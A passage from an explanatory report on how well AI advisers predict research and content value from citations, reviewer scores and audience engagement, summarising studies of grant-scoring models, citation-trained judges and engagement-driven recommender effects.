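Engagement data arrives sooner than citations or new expert ratings, but it has its own blind spots. Wang and colleagues recommend using a wider range of indicators and windows longer than the usual two or three years. How much a second signal adds depends on whether its errors differ from the first's. If two signals each correlate with value at 0.5 and their errors are independent, their average correlates with value at 0.63. If the signals correlate with each other at 0.7, as they might if both are biased towards established names, the figure is only 0.54.

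### Work that the signal leaves out

A signal can also change what people do, even when it perfectly measures the part of the job it covers. Critics of paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows when this would happen.

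In their simplest case, a homeowner hires a contractor. She can measure whether he finishes on time but not whether he is careful. He is willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how he divides it between speed and care, since he finds both equally hard. If she offers even a small bonus for speed, he earns less by spending time on care, so he puts all his effort into speed. If a careless job is worthless to her, she is better off paying only a fixed wage.

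A laboratory that must justify itself by citations may likewise stop maintaining a shared dataset, repeating other people's experiments or training students well. In the more general version of the model, the best reward for a measured task starts from the value of doing more of it and subtracts the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. The result can be zero or negative for a task everyone agrees is useful. But if doing one task makes the other easier, a stronger reward makes sense. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, so that strong incentives for the first don't draw effort away from the second.

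An adviser doesn't pay anyone, so this model of pay applies only once the signal affects money or careers, for example when a funder announces what its adviser reads. It matters less to a video maker who consults an adviser privately, unless her income already depends on the same figures.

### When a weak signal is better than none

Defenders of metrics reply that every way of choosing relies on proxies. A panel that looks at no figures still responds to how clearly an applicant writes, where she works and how confident she sounds, which are proxies that are harder to inspect. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, treats metrics as useful but accepts that some forms of distortion are unavoidable. The objection that citations are only a proxy is therefore weak, and it would be stronger if it named an available alternative that does better.

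If the alternative is close to picking at random, even a poor signal helps. With ρ = 0.2, options in the top 5% are on average 0.41 standard deviations better than random picks. Keeping the higher-scoring half and choosing among those by other means gains 0.16 standard deviations, with less exposure to extreme errors in the top scores. This suits routine choices, where there are many options, there is little time to read them, and mistakes do little harm.

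If the signal replaces a person whose judgement correlates with value at 0.5, the top 5% gets worse by 0.62. If their errors are independent, giving her judgement and the signal equal weight lowers the correlation from 0.50 to 0.47. The best possible weights would raise it from 0.50 to only 0.52, which may not be worth the effort.

A weak signal can also be worse than no signal for someone who wants variety as well as quality. In the pool where the signal scored new topics one standard deviation too low, they made up about 2% of the adviser's picks. A lottery would have raised that to 20%, but the average value of all the picks would have been lower.

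## Testing the adviser on past cases

A foundation can learn something about an adviser before relying on it by running a backtest, a trial on past cases whose outcomes are known. The foundation gives the adviser old proposals without their outcomes, then compares its ranking with the actual results. The trial costs little and puts no applicant at risk. Researchers have run such tests on published papers, grant applications and requests for laboratory time. Their headline results range from barely better than guessing to 83% correct, though much of that spread comes from how they chose the cases.

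### A judge trained on citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define taste as the ability to judge and propose research ideas with the potential for long-term impact. They measure a paper's impact by the citations it can expect over all time:

I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

Here c₁(p) and c₂(p) are the numbers of new citations that paper p receives in its first and second years, and E denotes an expected value. By this definition, a model has good judgement if, given two papers of the same field and age, it usually picks the one with the larger I.

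In practice, the researchers had to use the citations papers had received so far. Starting from 2.1 million preprints published up to the end of 2024, they paired papers from the same subfield and period. They kept a pair only if the more cited paper led by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of its own total. That left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

They used these pairs to train a language model, Scientific Judge, by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out answers and shifts towards those that earn a reward. The model receives both papers' titles, abstracts and dates, and reasons its way to a choice eight times. A correct choice earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Training makes the reasoning behind correct choices more likely, without giving the model any explanation of what makes a paper influential.

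The main test used 1,000 other pairs with wider gaps, of at least 32 citations and at least half the higher count. To get a pair right, a model had to choose correctly twice, once with the papers in each order. Random guessing would score 25%, and always picking the first paper would score 0%. The best version of Scientific Judge, with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), scored 82.7%, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model with no special training for the task, scored 81.6%. The difference is eleven pairs in 1,000, which chance could easily produce. GPT-5.4 was ahead in computer science, by 87.5% to 83.5%, and behind in mathematics and physics. So the training brought a fairly small model up to the level of a leading commercial one, which is useful to an institution that wants to run its own.

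Scientific Judge also scored 83.1% on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, all published after its training papers. It doesn't seem to rely only on recognising prominent laboratories, because trained models still beat their untrained versions by roughly 8 to 12 percentage points on pairs of papers linked to the same computer scientist and published in the same quarter. The skill carried over less well to biology preprints, where the score was 70.6%.

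Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train Scientific Thinker, a model that proposes a follow-up idea to a given paper. During training, it writes a group of ideas, the judge compares each with all the others, and an idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Three other language models compared ideas from before and after training, and their majority vote favoured the trained model in 81.5% of cases.

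That figure is weak evidence of the ideas' quality. Nobody carried out the ideas, and the three models had to predict which of two papers would get more citations, the same question Scientific Judge was trained on. Much of the gain also came without any training on citations. When an ordinary language model replaced Scientific Judge in training, the resulting ideas still won 73.0% of the time.

### What the definition settles in advance

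Tong and colleagues defend their definition by citing the philosopher David Hume, who thought the shared verdict of competent critics could set a standard for everyone. Citations are a much rougher verdict, because anyone who publishes can cite a paper, and people cite work for reasons other than admiring it.

Measuring taste by citations also makes the field's judgment correct by definition. A scientist who sees value in something her field ignores has bad taste on this measure, unless the field changes its mind before the citations are counted. Yet a laboratory might want her advice more than anyone's. The 2025 test left very little time for such a change, since its citations were counted in July 2026, about seven to eighteen months after publication. Highly novel papers tend to lag behind others in citations at that age.

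The definition also leaves out cost. A paper that took a month and a paper that took a decade count equally if they gather the same citations, but a funder has to consider what else the money could have bought. And because both papers in a pair come from the same subfield, the tests can't show whether a model would give good advice on the larger decision of whether to change subfields, such as when a physicist is thinking of leaving superconductors for batteries.

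Tong and colleagues accept that taste may involve more than they measured, including a sense of which experiments are feasible and which ideas are distinctive. They have shown that a model can learn from abstracts alone to predict much of what scientists will cite. This result is narrower than the claim in their title but still substantial.

### Scoring proposals for grants and laboratory time

Funders choose among proposals, and the obvious record to test against is what human reviewers thought of them. On their 2,267 British applications, which date from 2023 and cover social science, engineering and physical science, Thelwall and colleagues tested six open models, which a funder can download and run without sending confidential text to anyone. The best was Google's Gemma 3 27B. Averaged over ten runs, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores and 0.17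 with the average scores that panel members gave before they met. (A rank correlation compares positions in two rankings and ignores the size of the scores.)

Several things may explain the lower figure for panels. Only shortlisted applications reached a panel, and these were closer in quality. Panel members had also read the reviewers' scores and comments, which the model was not given. The model was given only the vision and approach sections of each application, without the parts about the team, the budget and ethics.

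The reviewers' averages are noisy, which makes the model look worse than it is. If everyone's errors are independent, we can estimate the model's correlation with the average view of a very large group of reviewers by dividing its correlation with a single reviewer (0.19) by the square root of the correlation between two reviewers (0.24). This gives about 0.38 for the model, and the same calculation gives 0.49 for one human reviewer. On these figures, the model is a somewhat worse reviewer than a person.

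The model's scores are useful only for ranking proposals. In the largest of the four funding calls, reviewers gave an average score of 4.09 out of 6, with a standard deviation of 0.83, while the model gave an average of 4.86, with a standard deviation of 0.25. A pass mark based on the reviewers' scores would therefore accept almost every proposal if applied to the model's.

*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) tests models on 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994. Gemma again did best. Its scores had a rank correlation with expert scores of 0.33 when it had only the title and summary, and 0.24 when it had the full text. The extra text didn't visibly help, though the sample is too small to show that it did harm. Sandström and Thelwall conclude that the scores are "pattern-based guesses" and that the models aren't evaluating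 the proposals in any meaningful sense. The models may respond mainly to the topic and the fluency of the writing, which a summary is enough to show.

Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold found in 1997 that women in these Swedish applications needed to be much more productive than men to get the same score. A model that matched those scores perfectly would also have matched the bias.

The highest agreement comes from the Spallation Neutron Source in Tennessee, where scientists apply for time on neutron beams. Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compare every proposal with every other in the same application round. They turned the wins and losses into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each proposal i a strength sᵢ such that

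P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

and finds the strengths that best fit the results. Fifty proposals need 1,225 comparisons, far too many for people. At less than half a cent each, though, ranking 30 proposals costs about $2, compared with about $1,650 for one human review of each.

The correlation between the model's ranking and the human ranking varied from 0.2 to 0.8 across rounds and was typically around 0.6. When the model tied proposals, Ding and colleagues ordered them by their human scores, which can only raise the correlation. The proposals are two-page requests to use one instrument, so reviewers may find them easier to compare than plans for several years of social science.

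### Putting the results on one scale

A correlation and a percentage of correct choices are hard to compare directly. If two quantities follow bell curves and have an ordinary correlation ρ, the chance that they put a random pair of cases in the same order is

P(same order) = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

The formula comes from taking the difference between the two cases on each quantity. These two differences also correlate at ρ, and the right-hand side is the chance that they have the same sign. A rank correlation ρₛ must first be converted with ρ = 2 sin(πρₛ/6). With ρₛ = 0.26, ρ is 0.27 and the chance is 59%.

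| Test | Rank correlation | Random pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| British applications, panel scores | 0.17 | 56% |
| Swedish fellowships, full text | 0.24 | 58% |
| British applications, reviewers' scores | 0.26 | 59% |
| Swedish fellowships, title and summary | 0.33 | 61% |
| Neutron beam proposals, typical round | about 0.6 | 71% |

Thelwall and colleagues did a similar conversion by another method and got between 57% and 61% for the four calls, which they describe as a relatively modest improvement on guessing.

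It would be a mistake to set Scientific Judge's 83% beside these figures. Its test left out the close pairs, which are the hard ones. Suppose every pair were exactly d standard deviations apart in outcome. With Q again standing for the share of a normal distribution above a value, the chance of choosing correctly would be

1 − Q(ρd / √(2(1 − ρ²)))

The same adviser that gets 59% of random pairs right would then get 65% of pairs two standard deviations apart, and 72% of pairs three apart. An adviser that gets 83% of pairs two standard deviations apart would get 69% of random pairs. The two-standard-deviation gap is only an illustration. A funder's difficult decisions are about proposals near the cutoff, where the gaps are smallest.

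The choice of pairs may also help explain why other results on predicting citations look so different. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) had leading models compare summaries of papers and found the models "quite bad" at predicting how quickly the papers gathered citations.

Two other differences favour Scientific Judge. It had to judge each pair correctly in both orders, so its accuracy on a single showing must have been between 83% and 91%. It was also predicting a count, whereas the grant models were predicting noisy averages of reviewers' scores. With three reviewers whose scores correlate at 0.24, even a perfect judge of what reviewers have in common would agree with their average on only about 75% of random pairs. For grants, 59% is therefore about a third of the way from chance (50%) to the realistic maximum (75%).

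### Projects that never happened

Few backtests measure more than how often the adviser agrees with reviewers, because a rejected proposal usually has no outcome to check. Agreement with reviewers is a poor substitute for knowing which projects turned out well.

Suppose a foundation funded 20 of its last 100 applications, and an adviser whose ranking correlates with the panel's at 0.27 picks its own top 20. About six of those picks will be projects the foundation funded. The other fourteen never happened, so nobody can tell whether the adviser was right to pick them. The foundation can therefore use its records to identify successful projects the adviser would have rejected, but not good projects the panel rejected and the adviser would have funded. Finding those overlooked projects may be the foundation's main reason for wanting an adviser.

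When Ding and colleagues checked their rankings against later publications, they could include only proposals that had received beam time, and human rankings had determined which ones did. Among these proposals, neither the human ranking nor the model's clearly separated the productive ones from the rest. On a measure where an uninformative ranking would score about 0.5, the model scored 0.48 and the human reviewers 0.47 at one instrument, and 0.54 and 0.51 at another.

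Ding and colleagues conclude that the model is no worse than people at finding proposals likely to lead to publications. That conclusion is fair, but it would also be true if both were useless at it. The human reviewers may also have already removed the weak proposals, leaving a set too similar for anyone to rank.

Citation tests have a similar gap. Scientific Judge learned only from finished and posted papers. Its 720,341 pairs exclude projects that ran out of money, or that found nothing and went unpublished, although avoiding such projects is a large part of choosing well.

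### Hindsight that leaks into the test

A language model has usually been trained on text written long after the decisions in a backtest, which may include later papers, prize announcements and news coverage. Sandström and Thelwall think their models are unlikely to have memorized who won fellowships in 1994, since such models rarely reproduce basic facts even about highly cited papers. But a model can learn which branches of medicine flourished after 1994 without memorizing anything about individual applicants.

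To avoid the most obvious kind of leak, Tong and colleagues tested Scientific Judge on papers published after its base models were released, which it couldn't have been recalling. The 30-billion-parameter judge still scored 81.4% on pairs of papers from September to December 2025.

A subtler leak remains in the citation counts. The training papers all date from 2024 or earlier, but their counts seem to date from about December 2025. They include citations made during 2025, and so carry information about which subjects became fashionable that year. The judge then predicted which 2025 papers would be popular. Somebody choosing a project in January 2025 would not have had that information.

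Abstracts leak in another way, because researchers write them after getting the results and report that the method worked, and by how much. A model that favours papers with impressive findings will predict citations well, but a laboratory deciding whether to start a project doesn't have those findings yet. Researchers can try to undo this by turning finished papers back into proposals. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did so for 1,099 submissions to a machine-learning conference and checked the reconstructions against the originals. But even a careful reconstruction describes a project that somebody completed, with the method in its final form.

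*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used proposals that had never been papers, which a language model wrote in answer to questions in AI safety. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points. Other researchers scored the same proposal higher an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time. Two other recent models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were close to chance despite doing very well on general tests of AI agents.

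With so few pairs, each model's figure could be off by about ten percentage points. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, when the two proposals answered different questions. Still, the gaps between the paired proposals were wide, and models much stronger than those in the grant studies had trouble with them. Because the test avoids hindsight, nobody knows which proposals were really better, so Baig and colleagues could rely only on the researchers' opinions.

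No tested procedure solves all of these problems. A funder running its own backtest can at least take four steps that none of these studies combines: give the model the application exactly as it arrived, use a model released before the outcomes were known, include close pairs in their natural proportion, and report how many of the adviser's picks have no outcome.

### Ideas that lose their lead

Many tests evaluate ideas without carrying them out. To find out how much this matters, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, paid 43 researchers to carry out ideas and write short papers on them. Each researcher was randomly assigned an idea in an area of language processing they knew, without being told whether it came from a human expert or from a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They spent 103 hours on average carrying it out, and could change details such as the dataset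 but not the central method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Model ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

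Reviewers rated the model's ideas higher than the human ideas on all four measures before anyone carried them out, and lower on all four afterwards. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more, but 43 projects were too few to show that those ideas ended up worse. People spent fewer hours carrying out the model's ideas (94, compared with 113 for the human ideas), which might explain some of the fall. Reviewers rated the code and its faithfulness to the original idea about equally for both groups.

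Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and a current one might keep its lead. The more important result for backtests is that human reviewers' scores for an idea were mostly only weakly related to the scores for the finished project. Among the model's ideas, the ones that reviewers had found most exciting even tended to score worse on excitement afterwards. The goal in the grant studies is to predict expert scores, and the experiment by Si and colleagues suggests that an adviser could become very good at this without learning much about which projects will work. Scientific Thinker's wins also came at the idea stage, when the ideas in this experiment still looked good.

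### Learning one researcher's taste

If citations replace judgement with the crowd's opinion, an adviser might learn from one person instead. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this with seven researchers who work on quantum algorithms. Each researcher compared 15 pairs of proposals to train the system and 10 more to test it.

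The system first scores every proposal on six criteria, such as novelty, importance and depth. It then predicts that a researcher will prefer A to B if

Σ wₖ (sₖ(A) − sₖ(B)) + adjustments > 0

where sₖ is a proposal's score on criterion k, wₖ is how much weight the researcher gives that criterion, and the adjustments come from rules that apply only in certain circumstances. The weights start from a general model of what is worth pursuing and shift as the researcher makes choices. Hindsight enters openly here. During training, a second program uses later results and citations to correct the scoring instructions, and a check rejects any correction that gives the outcomes away. Fan and colleagues don't claim to control what the underlying language model already knew.

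The full system scored 69.3%. A pair counted as correct only if the system got it right in both orders, and choices that researchers were sure of had more weight. The general model alone scored 68.0%, so with 70 test pairs, learning each person's taste added about one correct pair. This gain is very little evidence of personal taste, even though two of the researchers made opposite choices over the same proposals, and a single model for everyone has to be wrong about one of them. Starting from Scientific Judge instead of the general model gave a score of 64.4%.

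In *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), two doctoral students each rated 2,000 research ideas, and the researchers trained a separate model on each student's ratings. Given pairs of ideas, the models correctly predicted which one their own student had rated higher 77% of the time for one student and 80% for the other. Swapping the models lowered both figures to 75%, so much of what they had learned applied to both students. Models trained on ratings produced by three language models scored only 46% to 67%, which suggests that an adviser that relied on a language model's ratings would be a poor substitute for either student.

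Gu and colleagues then trained a small language model for each student to write ideas that the student's scoring model would rate highly. The students compared these with ideas from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, without knowing which was which. One student preferred the small model's idea in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 17 of 30. Choosing at random would produce 19 or more about one time in ten.

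The training also needed a second model to penalise ideas that were unoriginal, impractical or unfaithful to the literature. In a version of the experiment rated by a language model, the system with these penalties beat the one without them in 69 of 76 comparisons. A learned taste score is still a proxy, so a program that maximises it may find ideas that score well without being good.

Both projects answer part of the objection to Scientific Judge. They allow for a researcher being right when her field disagrees with her, and she can compare proposals without putting her reasons into words. But they define success as predicting her choices, so an adviser that copied a researcher with terrible judgement would pass as easily as one that copied a brilliant researcher. Telling these advisers apart would require carrying out the projects each recommended and comparing the results, which neither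 Fan and colleagues nor Gu and colleagues did.

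## Letting audience numbers decide what to make

Like a model trained on one researcher's choices, an AI adviser that relies on engagement metrics learns what people picked but not whether they were glad they picked it. It also learns only from what a platform showed them.

Platforms commonly rank content by predicted engagement. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including retweets, replies and lingering on it for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*). TikTok reportedly predicted how long a person would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment. Makers see the resulting views and watch time on their dashboards, and an adviser such as Ask Studio uses those figures to suggest ideas for the next video.

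Audience figures reflect both the audience's taste and the platform's decisions about what to show people. If a platform shows one video to ten times as many people as another, the first will probably get more views, even if a smaller share of those people like it. Dividing views by the number of people shown the video helps, but the platform also chose those people. A maker who follows an AI adviser that reads these figures may drift towards whatever the platform's ranking favours without deciding to.

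### What people engage with and what they say they want

Engagement capture can only happen where engagement and considered preference differ. Milli and colleagues measured this difference among 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown, using a browser extension, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants read the two sets mixed together in random order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

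Overall, people liked the ranked tweets slightly better, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they preferred unranked political tweets to ranked ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranked political tweets were much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations, and ranked tweets in general left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Twitter's experiments found that its ranking made people spend more time on the site. This evidence suggests that engagement is a worse guide to what to make for a political commentator than for a woodworker.

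The differences in preference are small, and people's survey answers may not match what they want, since someone who enjoys a quarrel may be embarrassed to admit it. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. And because they judged existing tweets, the experiment can't show what people would have written under a different ranking.

Some kinds of engagement are much closer to people's values than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) covers 715 American users of X in the autumn of 2024. The researchers used a language model to label posts with 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and compared these with the values each user professed. Posts from accounts people followed matched their values fairly well (average rank correlation 0.30). The values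 that X's ranking amplified correlated negatively with users' own (−0.15).

Likes and reposts correlated positively with users' values, from 0.22 to 0.41. Replies had almost no correlation with them, at −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans, perhaps because people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At 27 times the weight, replies would make up about two thirds of the weighted total if all other engagement counted as likes.

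Epstein and colleagues suspect a loop in which people reply to posts they dislike and the ranking then shows them more such posts, but they haven't tested this by experiment. Their figures on individual engagement come from just 149 people. In a second study, the ranking again ran against Democrats' values (−0.20) but very slightly matched Republicans' (0.04).

A maker can act on the difference between likes and replies even though its cause is unsettled. An AI adviser that adds likes and comments into one engagement score counts a hundred angry comments the same as a hundred likes, so it will suggest more of whatever made people angry. It helps to find out which actions the score includes and, where possible, to look at them separately.

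### Why people watch more than they want

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models people as having two selves, an impulsive one that reaches for the next item and one that thinks ahead, whose preferences the model treats as the person's real ones. The paper introduces the model with the example of a party guest who eats a whole bowl of potato chips and may be hoping that the host won't refill it, though the host could safely bring more salad if he finished that.

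Suppose someone is watching a series of videos. After each one, her considered self remains interested with probability q. Her impulsive self wants another with probability p, whatever her considered self thinks. A video is worth v to her on average while her considered self is interested, and nothing afterwards. She also gives up W for each video she watches, where W is the value of whatever else she could have been doing.

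Her considered self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) videos on average. After that, her impulsive self keeps her watching for another p/(1 − p). This gives

videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, she doesn't visit at all. The table uses v = 2 and W = 1.

| Change to the videos | p | q | Videos watched | Net benefit |
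|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| They hold her considered interest longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| They are somewhat harder to stop watching | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| They are much harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| They are as hard to stop watching as she will tolerate | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |

A session of ten videos can therefore leave her ten units better off or no better off, and you can't tell which from the session's length. Waiting for viewers to leave is also a poor safeguard, because the viewer in the model keeps coming back as long as there is any benefit left, then quits abruptly just after engagement peaks.

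Videos that are hard to stop watching can still be good for her. A lively presenter, for example, may make a lesson both harder to leave and more enjoyable. If the value of each video rises with p as v = 2 + 0.8p, her benefit grows from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5. It then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.9 and she is watching almost 14 videos at a time. Someone who raised engagement step by step would help her at first and harm her later, while the engagement figures improved throughout.

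Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform that tries to make its users happy but misreads their behaviour. A well-meaning creator who chooses topics by watch time could make the same mistake. They explain how engagement could diverge from benefit to the user, but don't estimate how often it does. Users' considered preferences may not always be right either. Someone who plans to watch lectures and ends up enjoying cartoons may have been wrong about what she would like.

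### What makers do in response

Models of how makers respond to engagement seem to give conflicting results. In *T-RECS*, Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) simulated makers who started out about equally likely to produce any kind of item. After each round, every maker shifted towards those of its own items that people had just chosen. Over time, each maker's output narrowed to a few kinds.

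This happened under every recommender system they tried. The narrowing was greater when the system recommended whatever was popular or whatever a user's contacts had chosen, but it also happened when the system recommended items at random, so the makers' habit of repeating their successes seems to be enough to cause it. The simulation did not include an AI adviser, but asking a chatbot for ideas based on a channel's most successful recent topics is a similar habit.

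Chance alone can start the narrowing. Suppose viewers like videos about chairs and boxes equally, and every video gets 1,000 views. A woodworker who happens to make six chair videos and four box videos gets 6,000 views for chairs and 4,000 for boxes. An adviser that compares the totals will suggest more chairs, and following that advice will widen the gap. Comparing average views per video would show no difference.

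Lucherini and colleagues don't assume narrowing is harmful, since a maker may just be learning what people like. Their results varied a good deal from run to run, and they averaged hundreds of runs.

*Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems* (Acharya, Vangala and colleagues, 2024) models makers who also take account of each other. Each maker divides a fixed amount of effort among several features of content, and earns engagement according to how many people see the work and how well it suits them. Acharya and colleagues proved that when no maker can gain by dividing their effort differently, each concentrates on a single feature. In a simple version where each user cares about only one feature, the makers also spread out across different features.

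When makers compete for viewers, some can do better by choosing a less popular subject. Say 60 viewers want only chairs, 40 want only boxes, and makers of the same thing share its audience equally. If two makers both choose chairs, each gets 30 viewers, but either could get 40 by switching to boxes. With ten makers, six would make chairs and four would make boxes, and each would have ten viewers. An adviser that told all ten makers that chairs were the most popular subject, without counting how many people were already making them, would work against this split.

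The two models are compatible because Lucherini and colleagues measured the variety within each maker's output, while Acharya and colleagues also looked at differences between makers. A platform could have varied content overall even if each channel kept making the same thing.

Acharya and colleagues also ran experiments with data on films, music and rented clothes. Makers became more alike when recommendations were more random. They specialised more when the system showed people whatever suited them best, which also left both makers and users better off. However, their model defines a user's benefit as engagement, so it cannot detect engagement capture.

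*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models a setting where engagement can differ from benefit to users. Makers can raise engagement by improving quality, which users like, or by using tricks such as clickbait, which users dislike but which takes fewer resources. Users skip anything that would leave them worse off than doing something else.

In the model, quality and tricks rise together. For example, suppose people will watch a video as long as its tricks don't outweigh its quality, and engagement is the sum of the two. A maker with 3 units of quality can add 3 units of tricks and get an engagement of 6. With 5 units of quality, she can add 5 and get 10. In both cases the tricks cancel out the viewer's whole benefit from the quality. Immorlica and colleagues also found a positive relationship between quality and tricks in Twitter data.

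This is a problem for any adviser that studies successful videos. The best ones may combine careful explanation with exaggerated titles and delayed endings, which are much easier to copy than the explanation. An adviser could find that these tricks correlate with success and recommend them to a maker whose work is too weak to justify them.

The model also predicts that making tricks more expensive can lower the average quality of what people watch, perhaps because makers then use fewer tricks and need less quality to compensate for them. Ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality once makers have adapted, and it can even leave users worse off than random recommendations. These results depend on the model's assumptions, which a real platform may not meet.

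### AI tools that advise makers

The evidence so far has covered platforms' rankings and makers who respond to the results, but not AI advisers that propose what to make. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested such an adviser in *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms*, but only on a simulated platform with simulated makers and viewers.

The adviser, an older OpenAI model called GPT-4, received a maker's profile, recent results and current trends, and wrote a three-day plan with a theme, hashtags and a caption for each day. Makers without it followed a fixed three-day template. Zhang and colleagues varied how many makers used the adviser, from none to all, and whether viewers could buy products in the app. They ran each of the 16 combinations three times.

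Average watch time was almost identical, at 9.68 seconds with the template and 9.67 with the adviser. Income from viewers' gifts rose by 3.6% with the adviser and became somewhat more equal among makers. Gift inequality fell from 0.62 to 0.58, on a scale where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one maker gets everything. The increase in income is uncertain because results varied a lot between runs. If the 24 runs for each planner were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

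Those averages provide little evidence about either engagement capture or homogenization. Zhang and colleagues didn't report whether the adviser made the videos' subjects more alike, and they didn't give the simulated viewers considered preferences that could differ from their behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues measured variety in a separate experiment, where GPT-4 predicted which hashtags would become popular and the platform promoted them early. Watch time rose by 1.3%, but views became more concentrated, with inequality rising from 0.89 to 0.96. The variety of hashtags stayed the same, which they take as a sign that subjects didn't narrow. But the variety score and its spread between runs were identical to three decimal places under all three policies they compared, so the measure probably didn't respond to the policies.

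There is better evidence from real makers about the smaller job of writing titles. *The Value of AI-Generated Metadata for UGC Platforms* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports a two-week experiment on a large short-video platform in Asia in August 2023. The researchers gave about a million users a tool that wrote a title for each new video, and compared them with a similar group who had to write their own. Viewers rarely notice titles on this platform, but its recommender system uses them to identify what a video is about.

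Access to the AI title-writing tool increased proper views (roughly, those lasting at least seven seconds) by 1.6%. Much of the gain came from videos that would otherwise have had no title. When makers would have written a title anyway, using the AI's version cut views by 37.9%. Makers who heavily rewrote the AI's titles did better than those who left them unchanged, although people who rewrite titles may also make better videos.

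The AI helped when a maker would have contributed nothing, and did harm when it replaced something she knew. The experiment tested only titles, but the same might be true of ideas for videos. If so, an adviser would help most when a maker has run out of ideas.

In newsrooms, AI can influence a story before an editor sees any draft. For *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026), Yu, Chi and colleagues interviewed 16 media professionals in Germany, China and Malaysia. The interviewees were fairly willing to let AI change a story's form but wanted to keep control of its meaning. Some also enjoyed adapting stories. One journalist had explained research on music and recovery from surgery using Taylor Swift for younger listeners and Metallica for older ones.

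Many of the journalists interviewed also used AI tools they had customized to find and research stories. These tools affect which sources and points of view a journalist sees, but the interviewees mostly treated gaps in the results as technical faults that better prompts or models would fix. They worried more about AI narrowing what audiences read than about it narrowing their own research.

An editor who checks the finished article can't see a source that the tool never found. The European Union's AI Act still exempts AI-written text on matters of public interest from its disclosure rule if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Interviews with 16 people suggest that a newsroom should look at what its tools leave out as well as what it publishes, though they can't establish how often good sources go missing.

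### When AI broadens what people read

AI doesn't necessarily narrow attention. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment at The Washington Post with 37,561 readers who searched its website in October and November 2024. Some saw only ordinary search results. For others, an AI answer citing up to five of the newspaper's articles appeared above the results.

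Readers who got AI answers read about a wider range of topics. Lee and colleagues measured this with an effective number of topics, meaning the number of equally read topics that would give the same spread. It rose from 4.6 to 5.6 for the average reader and from 44.4 to 46.4 for the whole audience. The ten most popular topics' share of all reading fell from 41% to 37%. Readers also had more in common, because more of them came across the most widely read topics.

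However, these figures count an AI answer as read as soon as it appears on the screen. If only opened articles count, the average reader's range didn't change significantly, but the audience as a whole still spread its reading more widely and moved towards less popular topics.

The experiment reveals a problem for editors who use clicks to decide what to commission. People given AI answers searched 29% more often but read 18% less of the newspaper's articles per search. Some of them probably found what they needed in the answer and never clicked, so an AI adviser that reads only clicks would undervalue the article that had informed them. Lee and colleagues suggest that publishers may have to reconsider how they interpret clicks. The experiment was about readers finding existing stories, so it doesn't show that an AI adviser would lead editors to commission more varied ones.

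### Asking the audience directly

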